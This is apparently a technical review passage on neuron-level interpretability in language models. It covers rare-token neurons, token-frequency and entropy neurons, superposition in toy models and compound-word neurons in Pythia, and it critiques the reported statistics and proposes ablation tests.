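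However, the contrast is between the shapes of two curves, and the curves don't show which neuron is at each point. The same neuron could come first in both rankings. Showing that the plateau neurons specialise in rare tokens would require comparing each neuron's effect on rare tokens with its effect on common ones, or at least reporting how far the two rankings overlap. None of the three papers does this. Liu writes that the plateau neurons are largely inactive on common tokens, but gives no activation rates.

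### Co-activation and avoidance in the reported figures

In the main text of the May paper, the evidence for co-activation is cosine similarity. Within the boosting group and within the suppressing group, the average is 0.41. Between the two groups it is 0.32, and among random neurons it is 0.03. These figures suggest strong coordination. The appendix gives Pearson correlations for groups of 50 neurons, and they are much smaller:

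| Model | Within boosting | Within suppressing | Within random | Boosting and random | Suppressing and random | Two random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
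| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 | 0.003 | −0.0004 | 0.008 |

A cosine of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.05 can describe the same two neurons, because cosine similarity does not subtract the averages. If both neurons have an average activation of $m$ standard deviations and a correlation of $r$, then

$$\cos = \frac{r + m^2}{1 + m^2}$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $m = 0.78$, the cosine is 0.41. The high cosines could therefore mean only that rare-token neurons have a higher average activation, relative to its variation, than random neurons. The paper does not report those averages, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but the correlations are still the better measure of whether the neurons are active on the same tokens.

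By that measure, co-activation is weak and does not appear in every model. Even at the highest correlation, 0.052, one neuron's activation accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of the variance in another's. In GPT-2 Large, both groups have lower correlations than random neurons, and in GPT-2 Small the three values are nearly equal. The random neurons in GPT-2 XL have an average correlation of −0.007 within one group and 0.008 between two groups, so the baseline is uncertain by about 0.015. Correlations exceed the random baseline most clearly in the two Pythia models and in the boosting group of GPT-2 XL.

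Weak correlations can still matter when there are many of them. If 50 neurons have equal variance and an average correlation of 0.052, the variance of their summed activation is 3.5 times what it would be if they were independent. For the random neurons in Pythia-410M, whose average correlation is 0.007, the factor is 1.3. The suppressing neurons in that model therefore vary together somewhat as a group, although the effect is hardly noticeable in any single pair.

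The evidence for avoidance is weaker. Liu and colleagues say that rare-token neurons systematically avoid being active together with other neurons, and their conclusion mentions "systematic anti-correlation" with neurons that process common tokens. But the correlations between rare-token and random neurons lie between −0.004 and 0.006, and five of the ten are positive. Independent neurons would have correlations near zero, but so would sparse neurons that are never active together (−0.004 if each is active on 0.4 per cent of tokens), so these values don't rule out avoidance. An average over 2,500 pairs may also hide some pairs that avoid each other and others that co-activate. Only counting how often the neurons in each pair are active together could show whether they avoid each other.

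One pattern in the table does favour the researchers' view. In all five models, rare-token neurons are less correlated with random neurons than two groups of random neurons are with each other. The differences range from 0.001 to 0.024 and have no error estimates. If the differences are real, rare-token neurons share slightly less of whatever makes ordinary neurons rise and fall together. That would make them closer to independent of the rest of the layer, but not negatively correlated with it.

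Although boosting and suppressing neurons have opposite effects on rare tokens, the correlation between the two groups is positive in every model, at 0.010 to 0.040. Liu and colleagues describe this as an antagonistic activation pattern, but the positive correlations suggest that the groups tend, if anything, to be active at the same time.

### Heavy-tailed weights

The May paper also looks for traces of specialisation in the weights. It draws on Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization theory, according to which training leaves a characteristic pattern in the eigenvalues of a weight matrix. For a group of neurons, the researchers take the group's rows $W$ of the weight matrix, each of length $d$, and compute the eigenvalues of $\tfrac{1}{d}WW^\top$. These measure how much of the group's weight lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few eigenvalues are far larger than the others,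 the distribution has a heavy tail. The Hill estimator summarises the $k$ largest eigenvalues in one number:

$$\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_k}\right]^{-1}$$

A lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Liu and colleagues report values from 1.57 to 4.30 for rare-token groups and from 6.37 to 9.33 for random groups. This is the largest and most consistent difference in the paper, and it develops during training at about the same time as the plateau. However, in the theory, values below 2 usually indicate specialisation, and only the suppressing groups of the three GPT-2 models have values that low.

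A heavy tail is a less clear sign of coordination. Suppose five neurons have orthogonal weight vectors with lengths 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. The vectors have no direction in common, yet $\alpha$ over all five eigenvalues is about 0.7, because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared lengths. Unequal lengths are likely in a group chosen by ablation, since a neuron with a longer output vector changes the residual stream more. One could rule out this effect of unequal lengths by rescaling all the weight vectors to the same length, or by comparing the group with random neurons whose vectors have matching lengths.

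Cosine similarity between weight vectors ignores length, so it avoids this problem. It ranges from 0.028 to 0.165 within rare-token groups and from 0.009 to 0.089 within random groups. The rare-token group has the higher value in all ten comparisons except the one for the boosting group in GPT-2 Large. Rare-token neurons also have slightly negative cosine similarities with random neurons, from −0.105 to −0.010. The weights are therefore somewhat better evidence than the activations that rare-token neurons have something in common and differ from the rest of the layer.

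### From a coordinated subnetwork to a distributed one

In the September paper, Liu and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the modular hypothesis, rare-token neurons form distinct clusters, and particular attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) send information to them. This would resemble a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to one or a few of several separate subnetworks. Under the distributed hypothesis, the neurons are coordinated but don't form clusters, and all tokens reach them through the same attention heads. They conclude in favour of the distributed hypothesis.

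The researchers' evidence for coordination is a group's effective dimension divided by its number of neurons. Across the five models, this ratio is between 0.72 and 0.81 for rare-token neurons and between 0.82 and 0.90 for random neurons. The gap widens with model size, from 0.09 in Pythia-1B to 0.17 in Pythia-2.8B and from 0.05 in GPT-2 Large to 0.09 in GPT-2 XL. The May paper also found a lower effective dimension for rare-token neurons, using a different formula. The researchers do not report equalising the variances or shuffling the activations across tokens, so unequal variances may account for some of the gap.

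For clustering, they linked the rare-token neurons by mutual information and ran the Louvain algorithm on the resulting graph:

| Model | Q, rare-token neurons | Q, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 |

It is somewhat unclear which models the first two rows describe, since the running text assigns them to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Only the difference in Pythia-2.8B is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent and infer that the neurons do not form clusters.

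That inference is hard to accept. The rare-token neurons have higher modularity than the random groups in all five models, and about twice as high in the three Pythia models. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, the chance of all five results pointing this way would be 1 in 32. Oddly, the two largest differences are not significant, while a smaller one is. This can happen if the random groups vary widely between draws, but the paper does not report that variation. A difference that fails a significance test may still be real, and these figures suggest that the rare-token neurons do fall into subgroups.

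A more basic problem is that the graph contains only rare-token neurons. $Q$ therefore measures whether the group divides into smaller communities, not whether it stands apart from the rest of the layer, which is what the modular hypothesis claims. If all the rare-token neurons formed one perfect module, with equally strong links between every pair and no links to any other neuron, there would be no smaller communities to find. The best $Q$ would be 0, and the researchers' criterion would classify the module as distributed. A suitable test would include every neuron in the layer in the graph and check whether the rare-token neurons end up in the same community.

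The word "spatial", which the papers use for this analysis, can also mislead, because neurons in an MLP layer have no location. Reordering them together with their weights does not change what the layer computes. "Spatially distributed" can only mean that the neurons do not form communities in the graph.

Liu repeated the clustering in Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL with a better-suited measure, signed modularity, which separates positive and negative correlations. He compared each group with 100 random groups of the same size and ran the algorithm 100 times from different starting points. Rare-token neurons scored between 0.03 and 0.11 and random ones between 0.04 and 0.09, and none of the differences was significant. This negative result is cleaner than the one with mutual information, but it has the same limitation, since each graph again covered only a selected group of neurons. The groups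 must also have been very small if the plateau contained only 15 to 20 neurons and Liu divided them into boosting and suppressing ones. He also removed all links with a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. The average correlations within the groups in the May paper were 0.052 or less, so this threshold would remove the link between a typical pair.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder (SAE) units that respond to a single token with polysemantic ones in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. Tokens outside the 10,000 most frequent account for 27.8 per cent of the single-token units and 52.9 per cent of the polysemantic ones. Rare tokens thus seem less likely to have a unit of their own, which fits the broader idea that they share capacity. These results come from the first layer and don't show whether neurons in the last layer form a module.

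### Attention heads and the rare-token neurons

Liu and colleagues tested for special routes by comparing attention on rare and common tokens in the layers just before the last MLP. The two attention patterns had a correlation of 0.89. Attention was also about equally concentrated on a few earlier tokens, with a Gini coefficient of 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones.

The researchers then ablated attention heads and measured the change in the rare-token neurons' activations. Removing the head they had selected for its influence had an effect size of 0.28 to 0.34, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered the activations by 45 to 50 per cent. For GPT-2 XL, Liu reports that removing the most influential head lowered the activations by 8.2 per cent, a random head by 7.4 per cent, and all heads together by 45.3 per cent.

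These results are evidence against a route that depends on one head. The route could still run through several heads that can replace one another, since removing any one of them would then have little effect. The results also lack a comparison with ordinary neurons. If an ordinary neuron in the same layer loses just as much when all the heads are removed, the result reflects how the layer works in general and isn't specific to rare tokens.

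### Ablating the neurons together

The three papers ablate MLP neurons only one at a time, never the rare-token neurons as a group. These ablations show that certain neurons causally affect the prediction of rare tokens. They don't show that the neurons depend on one another, that the group is necessary for rare tokens in particular, or that it would be sufficient without its neighbours. Liu and colleagues recommend that model editing target coordinated groups instead of single neurons, but they leave interventions on these groups to future work. Liu calls his findings correlational and asks for causal tests of whether the plateau neurons are necessary.

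One could mean-ablate the 50 boosting neurons together, do the same to an activity-matched control group, and compare how much each ablation worsens predictions of rare and common tokens. This experiment is missing, though it would not be difficult.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a related joint ablation in GPT-2 Medium. Cumulatively ablating the three strongest "confidence neurons" changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens) much more, in relative terms, than it changed the prediction error. The three neurons mainly regulate how confident the model is and have little effect on which token it ranks first. Neurons of this type may also explain many of the results on rare tokens.

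### Token-frequency neurons as an alternative explanation

A year before the May paper, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used almost the same procedure in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They mean-ablated single neurons in the last MLP layer on 25,600 tokens from C4, not just rare ones, and measured the absolute change in prediction error. They describe two types of neuron that regulate confidence.

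Entropy neurons have long output vectors that point in directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. They act through the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. If the residual stream has a length of 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length becomes about 14, so the rescaling shrinks everything else to 71 per cent of its former size. A 4-point gap between the logits of two tokens shrinks to 2.8, and if those are the only two tokens, the probability of the higher one falls from 98 to 94 per cent. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

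Token-frequency neurons change the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues take the logarithm of every token's frequency in the training text and subtract the average over the vocabulary, which gives a direction $v$ in the space of logits. They then ablate a neuron while holding the logits' component along $v$ fixed. If much of the neuron's effect disappears, the neuron works largely through that direction. They find such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, for example, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the actual token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens too often.

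A neuron like this would look like a rare-token neuron even if it responded to no particular rare word. If it adds $s\,v_i$ to the logit of every token $i$, and $s$ is small, the log-probability of token $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_i \approx s\Big(v_i - \sum_j p_j v_j\Big)$$

The effect on a token depends on how far its log frequency is from the average over the tokens the model expects. Suppose this average corresponds to a token that occurs once in 1,000, and $s$ is 0.1. A token that occurs once in 100 gains 0.23 in log-probability, while one that occurs once in a million loses 0.69. The neuron therefore affects the rare token's prediction error three times as much. It would count as a suppressing neuron because $s$ is positive, and as a boosting neuron if $s$ were negative.

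Entropy neurons could also appear in the ranking. They make the output distribution flatter or sharper, which has a large effect on the error when the correct token has a low score, as rare tokens often do. This matters most for GPT-2, because in GPT-2 Small entropy neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the token frequencies far more than token-frequency neurons did.

Confidence regulation could also explain some of the weak co-activation. Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sequences in which a 100-token passage occurred twice, and four of the six token-frequency neurons they tracked were more active during the repetition. These neurons evidently respond to something about how predictable the text is. Neurons that respond to the same thing would have positively correlated activations, whether they boosted or suppressed rare tokens.

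The May paper reports one result that may not fit this explanation. The cosines between the weights of boosting and suppressing neurons are positive, from 0.054 to 0.146, about as high as within each group. If the two groups moved the logits in opposite directions along $v$, their output vectors should tend to have negative cosines. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the reported cosines are between input or output weights. Positive cosines between output weights would count against a simple opposition along the frequency direction, while positive cosines between input weights would mean only that both groups respond to similar things, as the positive correlations between their activations also suggest.

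Liu and colleagues cite the work on token-frequency neurons as their inspiration, but do not report how many of their rare-token neurons are also token-frequency neurons. Both teams studied Pythia-410M, so one could compare the lists. One could also repeat the ranking on rare tokens while holding the component along $v$ fixed, and see whether the plateau disappears. Until someone runs such a test, the alternative is at least as plausible as a subnetwork that processes rare words. Under the alternative, the neurons would still share a function, but their contributions would add up in the residual stream whether or not they were active on the same tokens.

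### Whether rare tokens need a different mechanism

Token frequency can also make whole components look specialised. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They divided the vocabulary into frequency bands, added a mixed condition, and searched for circuits that perform the task in each case. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers that is enough to preserve most of the model's performance. They obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

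The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for low-frequency tokens were systematically larger. But connections that the search selected for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits that performed the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task whose two rules relied on different components, and the method detected it.

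This does not rule out rare-token neurons. Each MLP layer is a single component in these circuits, so the analysis could not detect specialised neurons within a layer, and copying a token from the prompt may depend little on how common the token is. The main comparison also left out the rarest band because too few of its tokens were suitable. The transfer test would work just as well for neurons. Researchers could select a group of neurons by its effect on rare tokens, ablate it, and measure the damage on common tokens in contexts where the model is equally uncertain. If the damage is similar to that on rare tokens, the neurons probably regulate confidence in general.

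## Compound words in Pythia: features carried by overlapping groups of neurons

A Pythia model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Text from the internet contains far too many such phrases for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers of Pythia models respond to them with small, overlapping combinations of polysemantic neurons. The theory behind this arrangement was developed on much smaller networks.

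### How a network can store more features than it has dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and then to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}\big(W^\top W x + b\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ adds a constant to each output. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$.

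Without the ReLU, the error behaves like a sum of two terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second term is interference, which grows when two directions are not perpendicular. Since $m$ dimensions allow only $m$ perpendicular directions, the best linear network stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

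The ReLU changes this balance. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the interference term becomes

$$\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The ReLU turns a negative product $W_j \cdot W_i$ into zero, so it adds no error, and a negative bias $b_j$ can cancel a small positive product. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore treats positive overlap between directions as the harmful kind.

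The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$. Feature 1 alone gives $h = 1$ and, after the ReLU, the correct output $(1, 0)$. Feature 2 alone gives $h = -1$ and the output $(0, 1)$. But if both are active at full strength, they cancel, and the output is $(0, 0)$.

Whether sharing the dimension is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose the two features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. Sharing then produces an average error of $p^2/3$. Dropping the second feature produces $p/3 - p^2/4$, even if the network outputs the best constant guess for it. At $p = 0.05$, dropping the feature produces about 19 times as much error as sharing. Sharing has the lower error as long as $p$ is below 4/7.

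Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity in trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active stored only the two most important ones. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in a later toy model with 1,000 features, most directions had a length near 1 or 0, and frequent features tended to be better represented. The amount of superposition also depended on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.

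### Which features share dimensions

Features in real text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on two pairs of features. The networks represented the members of a pair in perpendicular directions when they always occurred together, and in opposite directions when they never did. As the one-dimensional example shows, opposite directions fail only when both features are active. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, but directions from different sets overlapped.

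In the toy model, features can share a dimension with little interference because they don't occur together. This would explain why one neuron can respond to things as unrelated as "prime factors" and "Schönhe".

The rule has exceptions. The toy networks placed correlated features side by side when there was too little room for perpendicular directions, and merged them into a single direction when the features were also active often. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives these cases much more weight, and finds that overlap between correlated features can be constructive because one active feature helps to reconstruct others that usually accompany it. The resulting arrangements follow the features' co-activation patterns and appeared in both synthetic data and internet text, especially with few dimensions and with weight decay. Constructive overlap can occur alongside the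 ReLU's filtering of interference, and the paper doesn't settle when each dominates. If constructive overlap is common in language models, some neurons that seem to help represent a mixture of features may in fact help represent related ones.

### From shared directions to pairs of neurons

The entries of $h$ in the first toy model are not strictly neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

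When features were active on at least half of inputs, each neuron served a single feature. When they were active on 20 to 50 per cent of inputs, two of the neurons shared three features. When they were active on 4 per cent of inputs or fewer, training produced overlapping groups with precise meanings, in which every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, which is enough for ten features if each neuron takes part in four of them.

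These results call for caution because the researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the best, and because the task did not need the hidden ReLU. When the hidden layer had a bias, the network shifted its neurons into the range where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues then tested a task that does require the nonlinearity, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Neurons again became polysemantic as the features became sparser, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. The researchers expect superposition to occur in real models, but are much less certain about the geometry.

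### Probing Pythia for compound words

Gurnee and colleagues searched for such combinations in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used $k$-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a feature from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in a layer.

To choose test phrases, the researchers took the thousand most common two-word sequences in a held-out part of Pythia's training corpus and removed those in which either word made the other too predictable. They chose 21 of the rest by hand, including "living room", "prime factors" and "social security". For each phrase, they collected short passages that ended with it, and about four times as many that ended with only one of its words in the right place. The probe used only the activations on the last token and had to separate "social security" from phrases like "social media" and "national security".

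Many single neurons distinguished compound words from near misses almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. This did not show up in the probing data, where the only negative examples were near misses. For example, neuron 111 in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated sequences.

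Combining neurons removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security". Each also reaches 2 on certain other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The three activations then sum to 3 on "social security" and to at most 2 on any other phrase. A threshold of 2.5 on the sum therefore isolates "social security", which no threshold on a single neuron can do. The real activations are less tidy, but the three "social security" neurons follow this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues show similar examples for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B.

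Word sequences suit this arrangement because a token can complete only one two-word sequence at a time. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is active and the model has to determine which. A nonlinearity can often remove it by cutting off weak signals. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and is harder to remove. For independent features that are each active with probability $p$, alternating interference occurs at a rate roughly proportional to $p$ and simultaneous interference at a rate proportional to $p^2$, but simultaneous interference can't occur between two compound words.

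The weights give some indirect support. Gurnee and colleagues work out how to store $n$ mutually exclusive features in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. A ReLU recovers every feature exactly if

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

Five features need $\alpha^2 \approx 1.4$ and a bias of about −0.4, while twenty need $\alpha^2 \approx 20.4$ and a bias of about −19.4. Crowded features therefore need long weight vectors and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. But the construction describes features stored in the residual stream, each with its own output unit. Such weights could also have a cause other than superposition.

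To test whether any mixture of neurons would have done as well, the researchers multiplied the activations in early layers of Pythia-1B by random matrices and compared the 50 best resulting directions with the 50 best neurons. The neurons predicted the compound words better, which suggests that the individual neurons matter. Probes also improved as they used more neurons, up to a certain number, so the full group for a phrase may be larger than the two or three neurons that suffice to classify it.

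However, good prediction is weak evidence that a neuron belongs to such a group, because random neurons also predict fairly well. Across all the features in the study, from parts of speech to programming languages, probes with eight random neurons reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.76, compared with 0.91 for eight well-chosen neurons.

The larger gap is the lack of causal evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons for contexts such as French but report no ablation of the compound-word groups. They show that the sum of three activations indicates that the phrase has occurred, but not that later layers use this information. One could test this by ablating the neurons on the last token of "social security", singly and together, and comparing the damage with that from ablating activity-matched neurons in the same layer.

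A search for co-active pairs would probably miss these groups. Suppose "social security" occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and two of its neurons are each active on 1 per cent of tokens for otherwise unrelated reasons. In 100,000 tokens, the two would be active together about 10 times by chance and once more because of the phrase, so their correlation would be 0.001. In a sample of ten million tokens, that correlation has a z-score of about 3, but more than 20,000 of the 34 million neuron pairs in a Pythia-1B layer would score that high by chance.

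### An illustration with four neurons

Pairwise measures can miss overlapping groups even when every feature is common. The following example is invented.

Four neurons, A, B, C and D, carry six features, one for each pair: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. When a feature is active, its two neurons have an activation of 1 and the other two have an activation of 0. At most one feature is active at a time, and each is active with probability $p$, so $p$ can't exceed 1/6. Each neuron is polysemantic because it is active for three features (A is active for AB, AC and AD), but each pair of neurons represents only one feature.

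The toy model's formula recovers the features without error when $W$ has one column per feature, with a 1 for each of the feature's two neurons and a 0 elsewhere, and every bias is −1. If only AB is active, its sum is 2, the four features that share one neuron with it have sums of 1, and CD has a sum of 0. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU leaves a 1 for AB and a 0 for every other feature.

Now consider a researcher who sees only the activations. Each neuron is active with probability $3p$ and each pair with probability $p$, so the correlation between any two neurons is

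$$r = \frac{p - (3p)^2}{3p(1-3p)} = \frac{1-9p}{3(1-3p)}$$

All six pairs of neurons have the same correlation, whatever the value of $p$. It is about 1/3 for rare features, and falls to 0 at $p = 1/9$ and to −1/3 at $p = 1/6$. The same neurons with the same functions can therefore appear to co-activate, to be independent or to be anticorrelated, depending only on how common the features are.

Community detection cannot find the groups in such a graph, although every function in the example belongs to one. When the links are positive and equal, the division with the highest modularity puts all four neurons in one community, with $Q = 0$. Splitting them into two pairs lowers $Q$ to −1/6. The Constant Potts Model keeps all four neurons together if the link weight is above its charge $\gamma$ per pair and separates them all if it is below. No value of $\gamma$ gives the six pairs, so pooling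 the results from several values wouldn't help.

The structure is still in the data, but it is visible only in whole patterns of activity. At $p = 1/9$, every pair of neurons is exactly independent. If all four neurons were fully independent, one, three or four of them would be active on 51 per cent of tokens, but in the example the number of active neurons is always zero or two. Counting complete patterns would therefore reveal the six features. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many patterns to count, which is one reason to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

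Pairwise measures work even less well on larger versions. With $N$ neurons and one rare feature for each pair, the correlation between any two neurons is about $1/(N-1)$, or 0.01 for 100 neurons.

Ablation gives a clearer answer if the researcher chooses the right tokens. On tokens where AB is active, ablating A or B destroys the feature, while ablating C and D changes nothing, so the pair is both necessary and sufficient there. But ablating A and B throughout the text disables five of the six features, leaving only CD, which makes the pair look like a general-purpose component. A test that requires a group's ablation to damage only one function would reject AB, even though AB has only one function.

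### When two features are active at once

The four-neuron code works only if one feature is active at a time. If AB and CD are active together and their activations add up, all four neurons have an activation of 1, and the formula marks all six features as active. No decoder could identify the correct pair from these activations, because AC with BD, or AD with BC, would produce exactly the same ones.

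The error is different if the two features share a neuron. AB and AC together give activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. From these, the formula gives both features twice their true strength and adds AD and BC, which are absent. A more elaborate decoder could find the right answer, because no other two features at full strength produce these activations. If the neurons could only be on or off, it could not, because AB with AC, AB with BC, and AC with BC would all switch on the same three neurons.

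How much this matters depends on $p$. If the six features were independent and each active on one token in 10,000, two or more would coincide on only about one in 4,000 of the tokens where any was active. If each were active on one token in ten, two or more would coincide on about a quarter of those tokens. This is the same trade-off as in the toy model. Compound words suit overlapping groups because their features rarely coincide. Features that do occur together, such as a person's nationality and profession, would need separate neurons or a code with less overlap between the groups.

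### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer that multiplies two quantities can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, but even a simple mixture is enough. Take two features with non-negative values $x$ and $y$, and two neurons with the activations

$$a_1 = 2x + y, \qquad a_2 = x + 2y$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But a later layer can recover the features exactly, as $x = (2a_1 - a_2)/3$ and $y = (2a_2 - a_1)/3$, even when both are active. There is no superposition, because two dimensions hold only two features. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and have equal variance, the neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.8. The neurons would look like a strongly co-active group, although their activity mixes two independent features.

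The nonlinearity favours aligning features with single neurons, but less so when features are sparse. Mixing two features that rarely occur together seldom causes errors, so training may leave them mixed even where there is room to separate them. A network could also work without feature directions. For example, ten on/off neurons have 1,024 activity patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 memorised inputs its own arbitrary pattern. Every neuron would respond to hundreds of unrelated inputs, but no direction would represent a feature. Extreme versions of such codes need very precise weights, which training is unlikely to find.

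The reverse combination is also possible. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer has more features than neurons, so it is in superposition, but each feature needs only one neuron. Other parts of the model already represent whether the text is code or fiction, and this context determines which of its two features an active neuron represents. The feature can therefore be identified without the other neurons in a small group.

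Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition for the compound words, because the study tested only 21 phrases and each layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues infer that features outnumber neurons from the enormous number of phrases, names and facts in internet text. They suggest, for example, that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). Together with the comparison against random directions, this makes superposition the most plausible explanation, but nobody counted the features. It is also impossible to check whether the encoding fails when two compound words occur on the same token, because they never do.

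### Different concepts at different activation levels

How strongly a neuron activates can also help indicate which of its features is present. In the absolute-value task, Elhage and colleagues found that many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of the strongest activations therefore came from the primary feature, while weaker activations came from a mix of features.

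In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) report a similar separation in trained language models. They use "neuron" to mean an entry of a layer's hidden-state vector, not an MLP neuron, and their concepts are the class labels of text datasets, such as business or sport for news articles. For each class, the activations of a single entry had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the entries most active for a class, the distributions for different classes had different centres and overlapped little. They overlapped more in less active entries and in the early layers of GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues also found the compound-word neurons in early layers.

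To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each entry's activations for one class. They then compared setting the entry to zero only when its value lay between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$ with always setting it to zero. They intervened on half of the entries in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and 30 per cent of those in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

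| Model and dataset | Target class, always zero | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
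| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Limiting the intervention to the range damaged the target class about as much as the unrestricted intervention did, and damaged the other classes less. In GPT-2 the difference is large relative to the total. In Llama, the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points, so the ranges don't isolate one concept. The ranges are wide enough that some damage to other classes is unavoidable. If two classes have equally wide bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, a range extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of one centre contains 69 per cent of the other class's activations. Restricting the intervention also leaves more activations untouched, which would reduce the damage to other classes even if the ranges had no special meaning. Zeroing the same number of activations at random would show how much of the benefit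 comes from the ranges.

Haider and colleagues also used a loose criterion for polysemantic entries. They counted an entry as polysemantic if it was among the 30 per cent most active for more than one class. The encyclopedia dataset has 14 classes, so the average entry meets this threshold for 4.2 of them, regardless of what the model represents. The separate bell curves are better evidence than the overlap between the classes' most active entries.

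If MLP neurons behave in the same way, counting them as either active or inactive loses information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 1 for one concept and about 3 for another. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as active for both, and its partners for the two concepts end up in the same neighbourhood of the graph. Counting coincidences separately for each activation range could separate the two sets of partners. The partners would still be needed, because some unrelated phrases activate a "social security" neuron just as strongly as "social security" does, and only the other neurons in the group can then distinguish the phrases.

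## Features built from co-active neurons, and modules built from co-active features

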